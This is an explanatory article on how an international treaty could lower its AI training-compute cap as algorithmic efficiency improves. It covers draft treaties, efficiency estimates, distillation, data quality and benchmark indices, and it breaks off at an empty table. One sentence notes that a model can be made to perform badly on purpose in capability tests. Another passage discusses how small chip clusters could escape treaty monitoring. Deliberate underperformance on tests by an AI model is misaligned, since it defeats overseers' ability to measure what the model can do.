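# Measuring Algorithmic Efficiency to Adjust Treaty Limits on AI Training Compute

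## Why a limit on training compute would have to fall

Several proposals for an international treaty on artificial intelligence would prohibit any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on a computer. The total number of operations in a run is its training compute, and the level above which a treaty prohibits, licenses or monitors a run is a compute threshold. Researchers keep finding methods that reach the same result with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold would allow more capable systems every year. A treaty could lower the threshold to match these gains, but its parties, including rivals such as the United States and China, would need to agree on one figure for their size. No such treaty is in force, so the evidence comes from drafts, research on AI training and older treaties that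 relied on disputed technical figures.

### Why cap compute and not capability

To train a model, a computer runs large amounts of data through it and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. One Nvidia A100, a chip for AI work that performs 312 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, can perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). A training run of 10^24 FLOP would keep about 5,300 of these chips busy for a week at full theoretical speed.

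Total training compute depends on which stages are counted. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training, the first large run, because fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute when they wrote, and because downstream firms fine-tune the same model repeatedly. A recital of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that they would prefer to limit AI capability directly, and they use compute only as a stand-in. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every cognitive task. Until training ends, nobody can say with confidence what a model will be able to do,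 and by then it may be too late to contain a dangerous one. MIRI's companion post, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, makes this case at more length. Developers can calculate compute in advance from the model's design and the amount of data, and they already do so to budget for training runs that cost millions of dollars.

Being able to check compliance from outside probably matters even more for a treaty between rivals. Heim and Koessler argue that a company renting out chips can verify how much compute a customer has used without seeing the model's design or training data. Capability tests are much harder to check from outside. Small changes in a question's wording shift the score, the tester needs access to the model, and a developer can make a model do badly on purpose.

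Training compute is an imprecise measure of risk. Compute correlates with a model's loss (roughly, its prediction error), loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each of these correlations is loose. Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use a compute threshold as a first filter to pick out models for closer study, and generally not to determine what a developer must do. A treaty that bans everything above the threshold relies on it far more heavily, so an outdated threshold does more damage.

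### Algorithmic progress and the basic rule

AI companies use scaling laws, observed relations between compute and performance, to predict from small experiments how a large model will perform. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute team notes that these relations assume fixed algorithms and data quality. A better architecture or cleaner data shifts the relation, so the same number of FLOP yields a more capable model. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that a training method yields for a given amount of compute, and algorithmic progress is its growth over time. The annual efficiency factor measures that growth as the compute a fixed capability needs today divided by the compute it will need in a year.

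Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of 3 each year. They take this figure from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues; published estimates range from about 3 to 60. At a factor of 3, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take 3.3 × 10^24 in a year and 1.1 × 10^24 in two. If training above 10^24 FLOP were banned, this model would at first need ten times the limit. After two years it would exceed the limit by only about 10%, and five weeks later it would no longer exceed it.

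To hold capability where it was, the threshold has to fall at the same rate:

threshold(t) = starting threshold / cumulative efficiency gain

The cumulative gain is the product of the yearly factors since the treaty's starting date, so a factor of 3 in the first year and 4 in the second gives a gain of 12. If the factor stays at 3 every year, the numbers are as follows.

| Years since start | FLOP for a model that first took 10^25 | Indexed threshold, starting at 10^24 | What an unchanged 10^24 threshold is worth in starting-date methods |
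|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 2.7 × 10^25 |

Parties that leave the number alone for three years have in effect agreed to a limit 27 times higher than the one they signed.

Real gains arrive less evenly than this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to nearly two years of progress at a factor of 3 per year. Such jumps worry them because they could come with little warning. An indexing rule that used a constant yearly factor would miss a jump until the parties corrected the factor, so someone has to keep measuring the cumulative gain.

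The starting limit needs a margin too, because methods keep improving between when a treaty is drafted and when it takes effect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute team considered a delay of one to two years. At their factor of 3 a year, that would make a given training run 3 to 9 times more effective, and they added that newer data suggested a much faster trend. They set their ban at 10^24 FLOP, which leaves only a thin margin below the compute of openly released models such as DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10^24) and gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10^24). At 3 times a year, better methods would close the gap to DeepSeek-V3 in one year and to gpt-oss-120B in about a year and a half.

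### What the drafts provide

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposed a treaty, written with Akash Wasil, under which states would ban systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21. Article III requires the parties to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the moratorium level. It states that dangerous systems will need less computing over time because of algorithmic progress and other improvements, such as new prompting techniques. Article VI has an international agency adjust both levels, though the parties would still have to negotiate the agency's creation.

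The MIRI draft of November 2025 sets the same main limit, banning training above 10^24 FLOP. It requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Models that predate the agreement may receive at most 10^23 FLOP of further training. A technical body can change these thresholds, but either the United States or China can veto a change. A conference reviews the whole agreement every three years.

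The two bans at 10^24 FLOP might not cover the same training runs, because they count operations differently. Miotti defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues use either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw count, whichever is higher, so that a developer can't lower the total by switching to shorter numbers. Differences like this would have to be resolved before anyone could apply a common index.

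Other proposals start from quite different levels. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compares eight of them. Four concentrate on verification and name no threshold. Of the rest, one bans training above 10^24 FLOP, one above 10^25 and two above 10^27. Three also have a lower tier at which licensing or monitoring begins, at 10^22 in the MIRI draft and at 10^25 in the two with the highest bans. One of those two, published by Miotti and other co-authors in 2025, sets its ban a thousand times higher than the one Miotti proposed in 2023. An earlier review, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), found proposed thresholds between 10^21 and 10^25, though some of these trigger regulation rather than a ban. The thousandfold spread among the bans equals a little over six years of progress if efficiency triples each year. So even with a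 perfect index, the parties to a treaty could disagree widely about where to set the initial limit.

A falling threshold is also harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues would allow groups of up to 16 H100s, a newer Nvidia chip, to stay outside monitored facilities, because such a group would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the indexed threshold falls to 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP after two years, and the same 16 chips could reach it in under three months. To keep the two-year margin, the limit on unmonitored groups would have to drop to fewer than two chips. If the trend continued, Scher and colleagues write, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could monitor those or should want to.

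Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellite images reliably reveal data centres of about 10,000 H100s or more, though this estimate rests on a single open-source analysis. A group of 100 H100s fits into a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling equipment outside. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100s complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days. Clusters that satellites may miss could already break a ban at that level, and each reduction in the threshold would let smaller clusters break it too. The threshold has to fall less if algorithmic efficiency grows more slowly, which is a large part of why the MIRI draft also restricts research on algorithms and limits monitored runs to a list of approved techniques.

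### A figure revised by decision or a figure that moves by rule

Heim and Koessler distinguish two ways to keep a threshold current. Lawmakers can set a fixed value and have a regulator revise it, or they can set a rule that changes the value automatically. The laws they examined set fixed values. Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act obliges the European Commission to amend its threshold of 10^25 FLOP when necessary, in light of developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, directed the Secretary of Commerce to update its threshold of 10^26 regularly. Both treaty drafts likewise set a number that is supposed to change, but require a decision for each change.

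Heim and Koessler suggest two examples of a moving threshold, one tied to the highest-compute model at the time and the other set at a tenth of that model's compute. Either would rise as companies train bigger models, but would stay the same under a treaty that stops them from doing so. The indexing rule above also moves the limit, but according to measured efficiency.

The choice between negotiated changes and an automatic rule matters most when the parties disagree. Under the MIRI draft, a lasting change to the threshold needs the consent of both the United States and China. If either withholds it, the threshold stays the same and the treaty becomes looser as algorithms improve, by a factor of 3 a year on the lowest common estimate. Under an automatic rule, the threshold keeps falling unless the parties agree to stop it, though a state that dislikes the result can still dispute the measurement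 used in the formula. The parties could avoid measurement by writing a fixed rate into the treaty, such as dividing the threshold by 3 every year, but they would have to accept that this rate will drift from the actual rate of progress. Heim and Koessler would let regulators override an automatically changing threshold as they learn more about which models are risky.

They also think a threshold needs to be re-examined at least every couple of months, far more often than the drafts' conferences, which are held every year or every three years. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it rises by about 20% in two months and 200% in a year.

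According to Heim and Koessler, efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast the threshold may need to fall to track a given level of risk. If societies get better at coping with capable models, or if the models help defenders more than attackers, a slower decline may be enough, and the threshold might even rise. Cheaper hardware lets more actors afford a training run of a given size but doesn't change what that run can produce, so an index built to hold capability constant should exclude chip prices. For the same reason, Heim and Koessler suggest that the phrase "increased hardware efficiency" in the EU text may reflect a misunderstanding.

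Neither draft's clauses on thresholds and their revision specify how to measure efficiency. Miotti defines "algorithmic improvement" as a reduction in the compute, data, time or cost needed to develop advanced systems, or as an improvement in their capabilities. These quantities can change at different rates, and an index of FLOP needs only one of them. Article XIII of the MIRI draft lets the technical body test models from declared training runs to see whether the thresholds need revision, and leaves the methods to that body.

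Heim and Koessler considered a closely related measure, effective compute, which is the training compute a model would have needed to perform as well as it does if algorithms had not improved. They advised regulators against using it for now. Researchers had not agreed on which performance test to tie it to or when in a model's life to run the test, and outsiders might need proprietary information to check the result. This last objection is weaker against an index, because a treaty could still count plain FLOP for each training run and would need a single efficiency figure for the whole field only when it revised the threshold. The disagreement over which test to use and when to run it applies just as much to an index.

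## Deciding which efficiency gains count

Negotiators have to agree on what an efficiency figure measures before anyone can produce one. Published figures that look alike often measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) compares three of them for large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, found that the training compute needed for a fixed performance halves about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, guessed about 4. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gives a figure of about 3.

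Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running a finished model to reach a given score on standard tests, or benchmarks, fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They looked only at openly released models, to remove the effect of competition, and divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of 3 a year. This figure doesn't measure training compute, so a treaty that caps training can't use it.

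Amodei's estimate is about training, but Byrnes suspects that it counts some hardware gains as algorithmic. He imagines a company that gets 60% of the theoretical speed out of its chips. When it buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck and the share drops to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%. The company could report the recovery as a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, although a given training run takes as many operations as before. Epoch's figure comes from the 2024 study that the MIRI drafters rely on. Byrnes attributes most of the gain it reports to two changes in method that save more compute in larger runs, so the measured gain kept growing as companies scaled up.

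Training cost can fall much faster than training compute. Nanochat, a small open model, matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from tuning the software to the hardware, 5 from better learning methods and 8 from better data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations, so an index based on FLOP would show a 40-fold gain. Over seven years, that is a factor of 1.7 a year, while the cost fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. Byrnes's split is a guess, and he admits that he has never trained a language model.

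In *The Least Understood Driver of AI* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI defines progress as the reduction in training compute needed for the same capability, through better algorithms or data. This is roughly the definition an index would need. Ho, who led the 2024 study, now prefers the name "software progress" because most of the gain may come from data. His definition still leaves several choices to the negotiators.

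### Catch-up and frontier progress

Suppose a company reaches a certain benchmark score in January with 10^25 FLOP, and in December another company reaches it with 10^24. This tenfold fall in the minimum compute needed for that capability is catch-up progress. Frontier progress is the growth in efficiency of the methods used to train the most capable models at a given time. To measure it over the same year, researchers would need to know how much compute January's methods would take to match December's best model. No company is likely to use that much compute on outdated methods, so researchers extrapolate from smaller runs.

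The two rates can differ widely because latecomers can train on the first model's outputs and copy its developer's published methods, and they know that the goal is within reach. Ho points out that training on a larger model's outputs reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but doesn't produce new ones. If the largest run so far used 10^25 FLOP, developers can't use this method to get more out of another run of that size. Frontier progress could also be faster than catch-up progress, if extra compute improves the most capable models so little that only better methods make much difference. But *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher of MIRI (2025), estimates that catch-up progress was a factor of 16 to 60 a year from 2023 to 2025, far above the factor of 3 in the treaty he co-drafted.

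Setting a cap to keep a known capability out of reach requires the catch-up figure. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP gave real help with biological weapons, the parties would want to know the smallest training run that could produce a similar model, whether its developer had a new idea or copied the first developer. Frontier progress is relevant to estimating how much further the best models would advance if compute stopped growing.

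The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is a harder case because it aims to prevent superintelligence, and catch-up progress cannot be measured for a capability that nobody has reached. Its parties could still use catch-up progress on existing capabilities as a cautious substitute. The threshold would then fall when developers matched old models with less compute, as well as when they made real advances, so it would probably fall faster than the treaty's aim requires.

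The parties also need to decide whose methods count. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) describes an analysis of 809 language models in which Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson separated progress shared across the field from the advantages of particular companies. A treaty index should include both, because a single company with a private method can achieve a capability with less compute than the cap allows, even if the average developer is years behind.

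### Which compute goes into the total

An efficiency figure is a ratio between two amounts of compute, so it depends on which training stages each amount includes. Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training because fine-tuning used little compute. Since then, developers have expanded post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that follow the first large run. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Edelman, Denain and colleagues, Epoch AI, 2025) explains that OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

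Suppose an older model used 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 10^22 for post-training, and a newer model reaches the same score with 2 × 10^23 FLOP for pre-training and 6 × 10^23 for post-training. An index of pre-training alone would show a fivefold gain, but total training compute fell by only about a fifth. A treaty that limits total training compute would cut its threshold far too much if it used that index. Ho finds too little public data on post-training compute to establish a trend, so an index that includes it would need figures from developers.

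Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computation that optimises an AI's parameters, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for good training settings, as long as they update parameters. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act (2025) are more detailed. Developers must count the compute they use to generate private synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model. If they generate 100 samples and keep the best 10, all 100 count. If they merge existing models into a new one, the compute behind those models counts too. They may leave out the compute used for exploratory research, for auxiliary models that grade answers during reinforcement learning, and for publicly accessible synthetic data, which may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.

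The Commission accepts any method of estimating training compute that is accurate to within 30%. That may be accurate enough to decide whether a law covers a model, but an efficiency index compares two models. If one estimate is too high and the other too low, their ratio could be off by a factor of nearly 1.9, which equals about seven months of progress if efficiency triples each year.

The Commission also lets developers leave out the teacher's training compute in distillation, where a smaller model, the student, learns to imitate a larger one, the teacher. This exception probably matters more for an index than the others do. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. If the same ratio held for a teacher trained with 10^25 FLOP, the student would reach about the same capability with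 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

| What goes into the student's total | FLOP | Apparent efficiency gain over the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 3 × 10^23 | 33 |
| The same, plus a tenth of the teacher's (if ten students share it) | 1.3 × 10^24 | 7.7 |
| The same, plus all of the teacher's | 1.03 × 10^25 | 0.97 |

If only the student's own training compute is counted, it represents more than three years of progress at a factor of 3 per year. But training both models took slightly more compute than training the teacher alone would have.

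Either way of counting can work, provided that the cap and the index use the same one. Suppose the cap counts only the student's training, but the index also counts the teacher's. The index then shows no gain, so the threshold stays at 10^24 FLOP, and the student stays well under it with nearly all the capability of a model trained with ten times the limit. If instead the cap counts the teacher's training and the index leaves it out, the threshold falls 33-fold to offset a method that the cap already blocks.

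Adding the teacher's compute to every student's total would close this loophole in principle, but the rule would be hard to enforce. Anyone can download openly released models and use them as teachers, and inspectors would struggle to prove which model wrote a given text. The definition by Scher and colleagues doesn't appear to count the teacher's compute, because neither training the teacher nor generating its outputs updates the student's parameters. An index for their treaty should therefore leave it out too, and the parties would have to accept that the threshold falls faster.

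Another option is for the technical body to keep distillation off the draft's list of approved techniques for monitored runs, where inspectors would at least have access to the training data. A cap on training compute would also keep developers from training better teacher models, so the gains from distillation should shrink over time.

### Better data

Developers can also save compute by training on better data. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data accounts for most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. He concedes that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more, for instance through reinforcement learning and a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters. Ho is mostly persuaded. Progress at a factor of 10 a year would make the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2,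 which came out almost six years earlier, and their designs don't look different enough to him to explain that. He still has doubts, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data also found very fast progress.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this question experimentally. They collected openly published training recipes from 2019 to 2025, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and public text collections from the same years. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens (word fragments) from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, is far larger and much more carefully filtered. They trained small models from scratch on combinations of recipe and text, using 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. They calculated the gain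 from a newer recipe or collection by dividing the compute the reference version needed to reach a given score by the least compute the newer one needed to reach it.

At 10^19 FLOP, better data brought a 12.0-fold gain over the six years and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain, which multiply to about 44. But when Patel and Han changed both at once, comparing the 2019 data and recipe with those from 2025, they found a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the period. A technical panel that measured data and recipes separately and multiplied the results would have overstated the gain threefold.

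Their largest run used a hundred-thousandth of the compute the MIRI draft would allow, and they doubt the split would hold for large models. Small models have little capacity, so they gain more from carefully selected text than large models, which can absorb mediocre text. Heavy filtering can also leave so little text that the developer has to repeat it dozens of times. Many newer recipes mainly kept large runs from breaking down, a benefit that hardly shows in small experiments. *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studies how cleaning and rewriting text changes the relation between compute and performance, using over 2,000 trained models with up to 8 billion parameters. An index would need this kind of evidence from runs close in size to those it governs.

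A reader commented on the article that Patel and Han should have compared models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Patel and Han had already ruled out a closely related measure, prediction error on one fixed dataset, because their models were trained on different datasets. Perplexity would be the wrong measure for a treaty in any case.

Measuring efficiency by performance on a fixed body of text would miss much of the gain from better training data. Byrnes notes that better data improves this performance only slightly, while companies spend billions on data because it makes models better at actual tasks.

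Better data lets a run of a given size produce a more capable model, just as better algorithms do, so the index should include gains from data. Those gains would also be difficult to separate from algorithmic ones. One commenter on Byrnes's post observes that better algorithms produce better synthetic data, and that the problem sets for training reasoning models would have been useless before someone invented the training method. The distinction between data and algorithms is more useful for predicting how long gains will last than for deciding which ones to count. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and filtering a fixed stock of text can yield only limited gains.

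### Computation at use

Some gains come from using more computation each time someone runs a model. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024, write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Berg (2025) estimated how much extra pre-training would have improved scores as much. They fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models. They used it to estimate the compute that GPT-4o, the likely predecessor of o1, would have needed to match o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's actual pre-training compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the ratio was about 9. Across several tests and pairs of models it ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of around 10.

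Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended reasoning, which let Ho and Berg separate the effect of the new training from the effect of longer answers. The two contributed about equally, and because their effects multiply, each accounts for roughly a factor of 3 in a tenfold gain. Extended reasoning increased the model's output 10 to 20 times.

The estimate is rough because Ho and Berg had to guess which older model each reasoning model was developed from, and they ignored other improvements in the same period. The gain also varies by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks they checked showed essentially no improvement, while mathematics improved a great deal. Still, reasoning has clearly sped up progress among the best models. Epoch AI reports that the top score on its index of general capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points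 a year for models without reasoning.

If testers limit every model to short answers, an index will record only the part of this gain that comes from training. If they let models reason without limit, the index will record all of it, but may also keep rising simply because testers use more compute. A cap on training doesn't stop users from paying for longer answers, so testing with short answers would understate what a capped model can do. A generous but fixed compute budget for each task seems the best compromise. One possible reference point is the compute that the 16 H100 chips the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored could supply in an hour at full speed, or about 5.7 × 10^19 FLOP per task.

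### A definition for the annex

The choices above lead to a definition along these lines:

> The efficiency gain on a given date is the least counted compute any developer had used to reach the reference capability by the treaty's starting date, divided by the least any developer has used to reach it by the given date.
>
> (a) The reference capability is a fixed level of performance on the reference task set that at least one model had reached by the starting date.
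>
> (b) Counted compute includes all FLOP used to update the model's parameters, in pre-training and post-training, and all FLOP used to generate non-public training data for it, including data that the developer discards. If the model incorporates another model's parameters, that model's training compute also counts.
>
> (c) Counted compute excludes the training compute of a teacher model whose outputs the developer uses as training data.
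>
> (d) Savings in FLOP from better data count as efficiency gains, but cheaper chips and faster use of the same chips do not.
>
> (e) During testing, a model may use up to [a fixed number of] FLOP per task.
>
> (f) The parties apply paragraphs (b) and (c) in the same way when they check a training run against the compute threshold.

Paragraph (b) goes further than the definition by Scher and colleagues, which would need an addition to cover synthetic data. The panel could publish a second figure that includes teacher models, to show the parties how much of the gain depends on existing models.

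The definition excludes methods that help only above the reference capability and runs that developers keep secret. It also excludes better prompts and tools, unless the testers use them. Scher and colleagues likewise exclude prompting from the methods their treaty covers, but Miotti takes it into account.

It also doesn't fit the MIRI draft's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that predate the agreement. The original training of those models doesn't count towards that limit. To index the limit, the panel would have to measure how much capability 10^23 FLOP of additional training can add to the best existing model, and developers have published very little of the information needed to do that.

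## Choosing the reference tasks

The draft definition measures efficiency at a fixed level of performance on a set of reference tasks but does not specify the tasks. The choice of tasks can change the measured rate of progress by a factor of two or more. Researchers have measured progress by how well models predict text, by scores on a single benchmark, and by indices that combine many benchmarks.

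### Prediction error and single benchmarks

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, so researchers can grade it by how much probability it gave to the token that followed. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the source of the MIRI drafters' factor of 3, uses this prediction error to compare more than 200 models on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older text collection. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

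Prediction error changes smoothly as compute grows, and it can separate very weak models from very strong ones. The models in this study differ in training compute by more than eight orders of magnitude. But nobody knows at what level of prediction error a model could help build a biological weapon. The measure also misses much of the gain from better data, and Ho and colleagues deliberately left out post-training and step-by-step reasoning. An index based on prediction error would probably understate how fast the compute needed to train useful capabilities is falling.

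A benchmark score is easier to understand. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) used the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as its fixed level. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the test pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. By 2019, a newer model needed one forty-fourth of the training compute to reach the same accuracy.

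But benchmarks saturate. Once the best models all score close to 100% on a benchmark, its scores no longer show which is better. Hernandez and Brown note that models took 15 years to match people on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 7 years on ImageNet, but only 9 months on GLUE, a set of language tests. Saturation matters less for measuring catch-up progress, because the target level of performance stays fixed. ImageNet still worked well for Hernandez and Brown in 2019, long after the best models had passed AlexNet.

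Deciding where to set the level is harder. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a curve to published results for more than a hundred image models. They used it to calculate how fast compute requirements fell at different levels of accuracy, this time counting only a model's single best guess.

| Accuracy level | Halving time in months | Annual efficiency factor |
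|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5 |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7 |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000 |

The last row is an artefact, because older methods might need almost unlimited compute to reach 88%, which makes any method that gets there look like an enormous advance. The draft definition keeps the panel from relying on such extrapolations by requiring a level that some model had reached by the treaty's starting date. But even choosing 84% instead of 60% would leave the threshold more than ten times lower after five years.

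Hernandez and Brown found that the choice of reference level mattered less. The compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy halved every 16 months, and the compute needed to match ResNet-50, a later and more accurate model, halved every 17 months. But they found that a tiny change in the reference score can greatly change the measured gain, because the last fraction of a point takes a lot of compute. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. A technical panel could reduce this problem by counting each model's compute only up to the point in training where it reaches the reference level, but it would need developers to provide intermediate versions of their models.

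### Combining many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, place models on a common scale even if they never took the same test. Their method gives each AI model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get 50%. With a higher slope, scores rise from near 0 to near 100% over a narrower range of capability.

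These numbers have no natural zero or unit. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, to 0 and its slope to 1. They then use a computer to search for the values that best fit all the known scores at once.

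On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, has 2.65. The formula predicts that they would score 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, and 17% and 93% on a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4. The hypothetical benchmark would distinguish these two models far better, while WinoGrande remains useful for weaker ones. Scores from models tested on both would put the two benchmarks on the same scale.

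Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. They dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to link the tests. They used the scale to look for sudden accelerations and to estimate efficiency gains, which they put at about sixfold a year, with a very wide range. Epoch AI maintains a live version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now draws on 41 benchmarks.

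For a treaty, the main advantage is that no single test decides the result. When Ho and colleagues repeated their analysis 100 times with randomly chosen benchmarks removed, the estimated growth in the best models' capability mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set. The panel could also add new tests as old ones stop being useful.

A capability score of 2.65 means little to a diplomat, but Ho and colleagues found that these scores correspond fairly well to a more familiar measure, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Their conversion gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that distances on the scale depend on modelling assumptions, as they do with IQ. This is less of a problem for an index tied to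 a fixed capability level, because the panel mainly has to decide which models have reached that level.

A bigger problem is that small differences in capability correspond to large differences in compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that doubling a model's training compute adds only about 0.12 units of capability. They also compared benchmarks from 2024 onwards that AI companies report results for with ones they don't. Models measured 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks. The gap wasn't statistically significant, but it would change an efficiency index by a factor of two.

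Earlier estimates also change when the data change. Adding results from before 2023 lowered GPT-5's estimated capability from 2.65 to 2.61, a difference equivalent to about a fifth of its training compute. To prevent such shifts, the parties could freeze the difficulties and slopes at the starting date and estimate only the capabilities of new models. They would also have to agree on how much each subject counts. The method gives every benchmark its own weight, so a party that wanted coding to count for more could propose splitting one coding test into two.

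The existing index isn't designed for the models that a treaty would need to follow. In a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI's staff explain that they test the most capable models first, so coverage of smaller ones is less complete, and that compute figures for closed models are scarce. Catch-up progress appears in smaller models that match older, larger ones, so the panel would have to test many smaller models itself.

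### One capability or several

Ho and colleagues use a single number for a model's capabilities for simplicity, though they acknowledge that it can't describe them fully. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* provides some support for this approach. It compares how 17 benchmarks rank the same models and finds a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different ones. But as Epoch AI points out in *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, models released years apart differ on almost any task, so sparse data over a long period make benchmarks look more alike than they are for current models.

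The stitching model's errors suggest the opposite. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that companies optimise for different skills.

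Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for such patterns across the whole dataset. One general component accounts for about half the variation in scores. A much weaker component of borderline statistical significance distinguishes models that are good at carrying out computer tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that fit this profile best are all versions of Claude.

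Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component. A single ability may explain all the scores, or developers may work on every skill at once, with separate training data for each. If the second explanation is right, a small model could match an older one on the reference tasks and still be far better or worse at biology. Epoch AI sees a little evidence for it in the Claude pattern and in heavy spending on specialised training data.

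*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, scores models on four axes instead of one: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long computer tasks and older question-answering tests. It predicts left-out scores much better than a single axis does. But only 6% of its table of scores is filled, and without extra assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of axes. One of these assumptions is that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last, which a treaty index should not take for granted. Even with the assumptions, four of ten runs placed some older or smaller models differently.

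Other researchers also disagree about how many abilities underlie language models' scores. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one study that found three factors and another that found only one. The parties can avoid much of this dispute by putting the tasks they fear into the reference set, instead of inferring performance on them from a general score.

### How fast different tasks have progressed

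Measured rates vary a good deal between tasks, though part of the variation comes from the methods.

| Task | Study | What fell | Halving time | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
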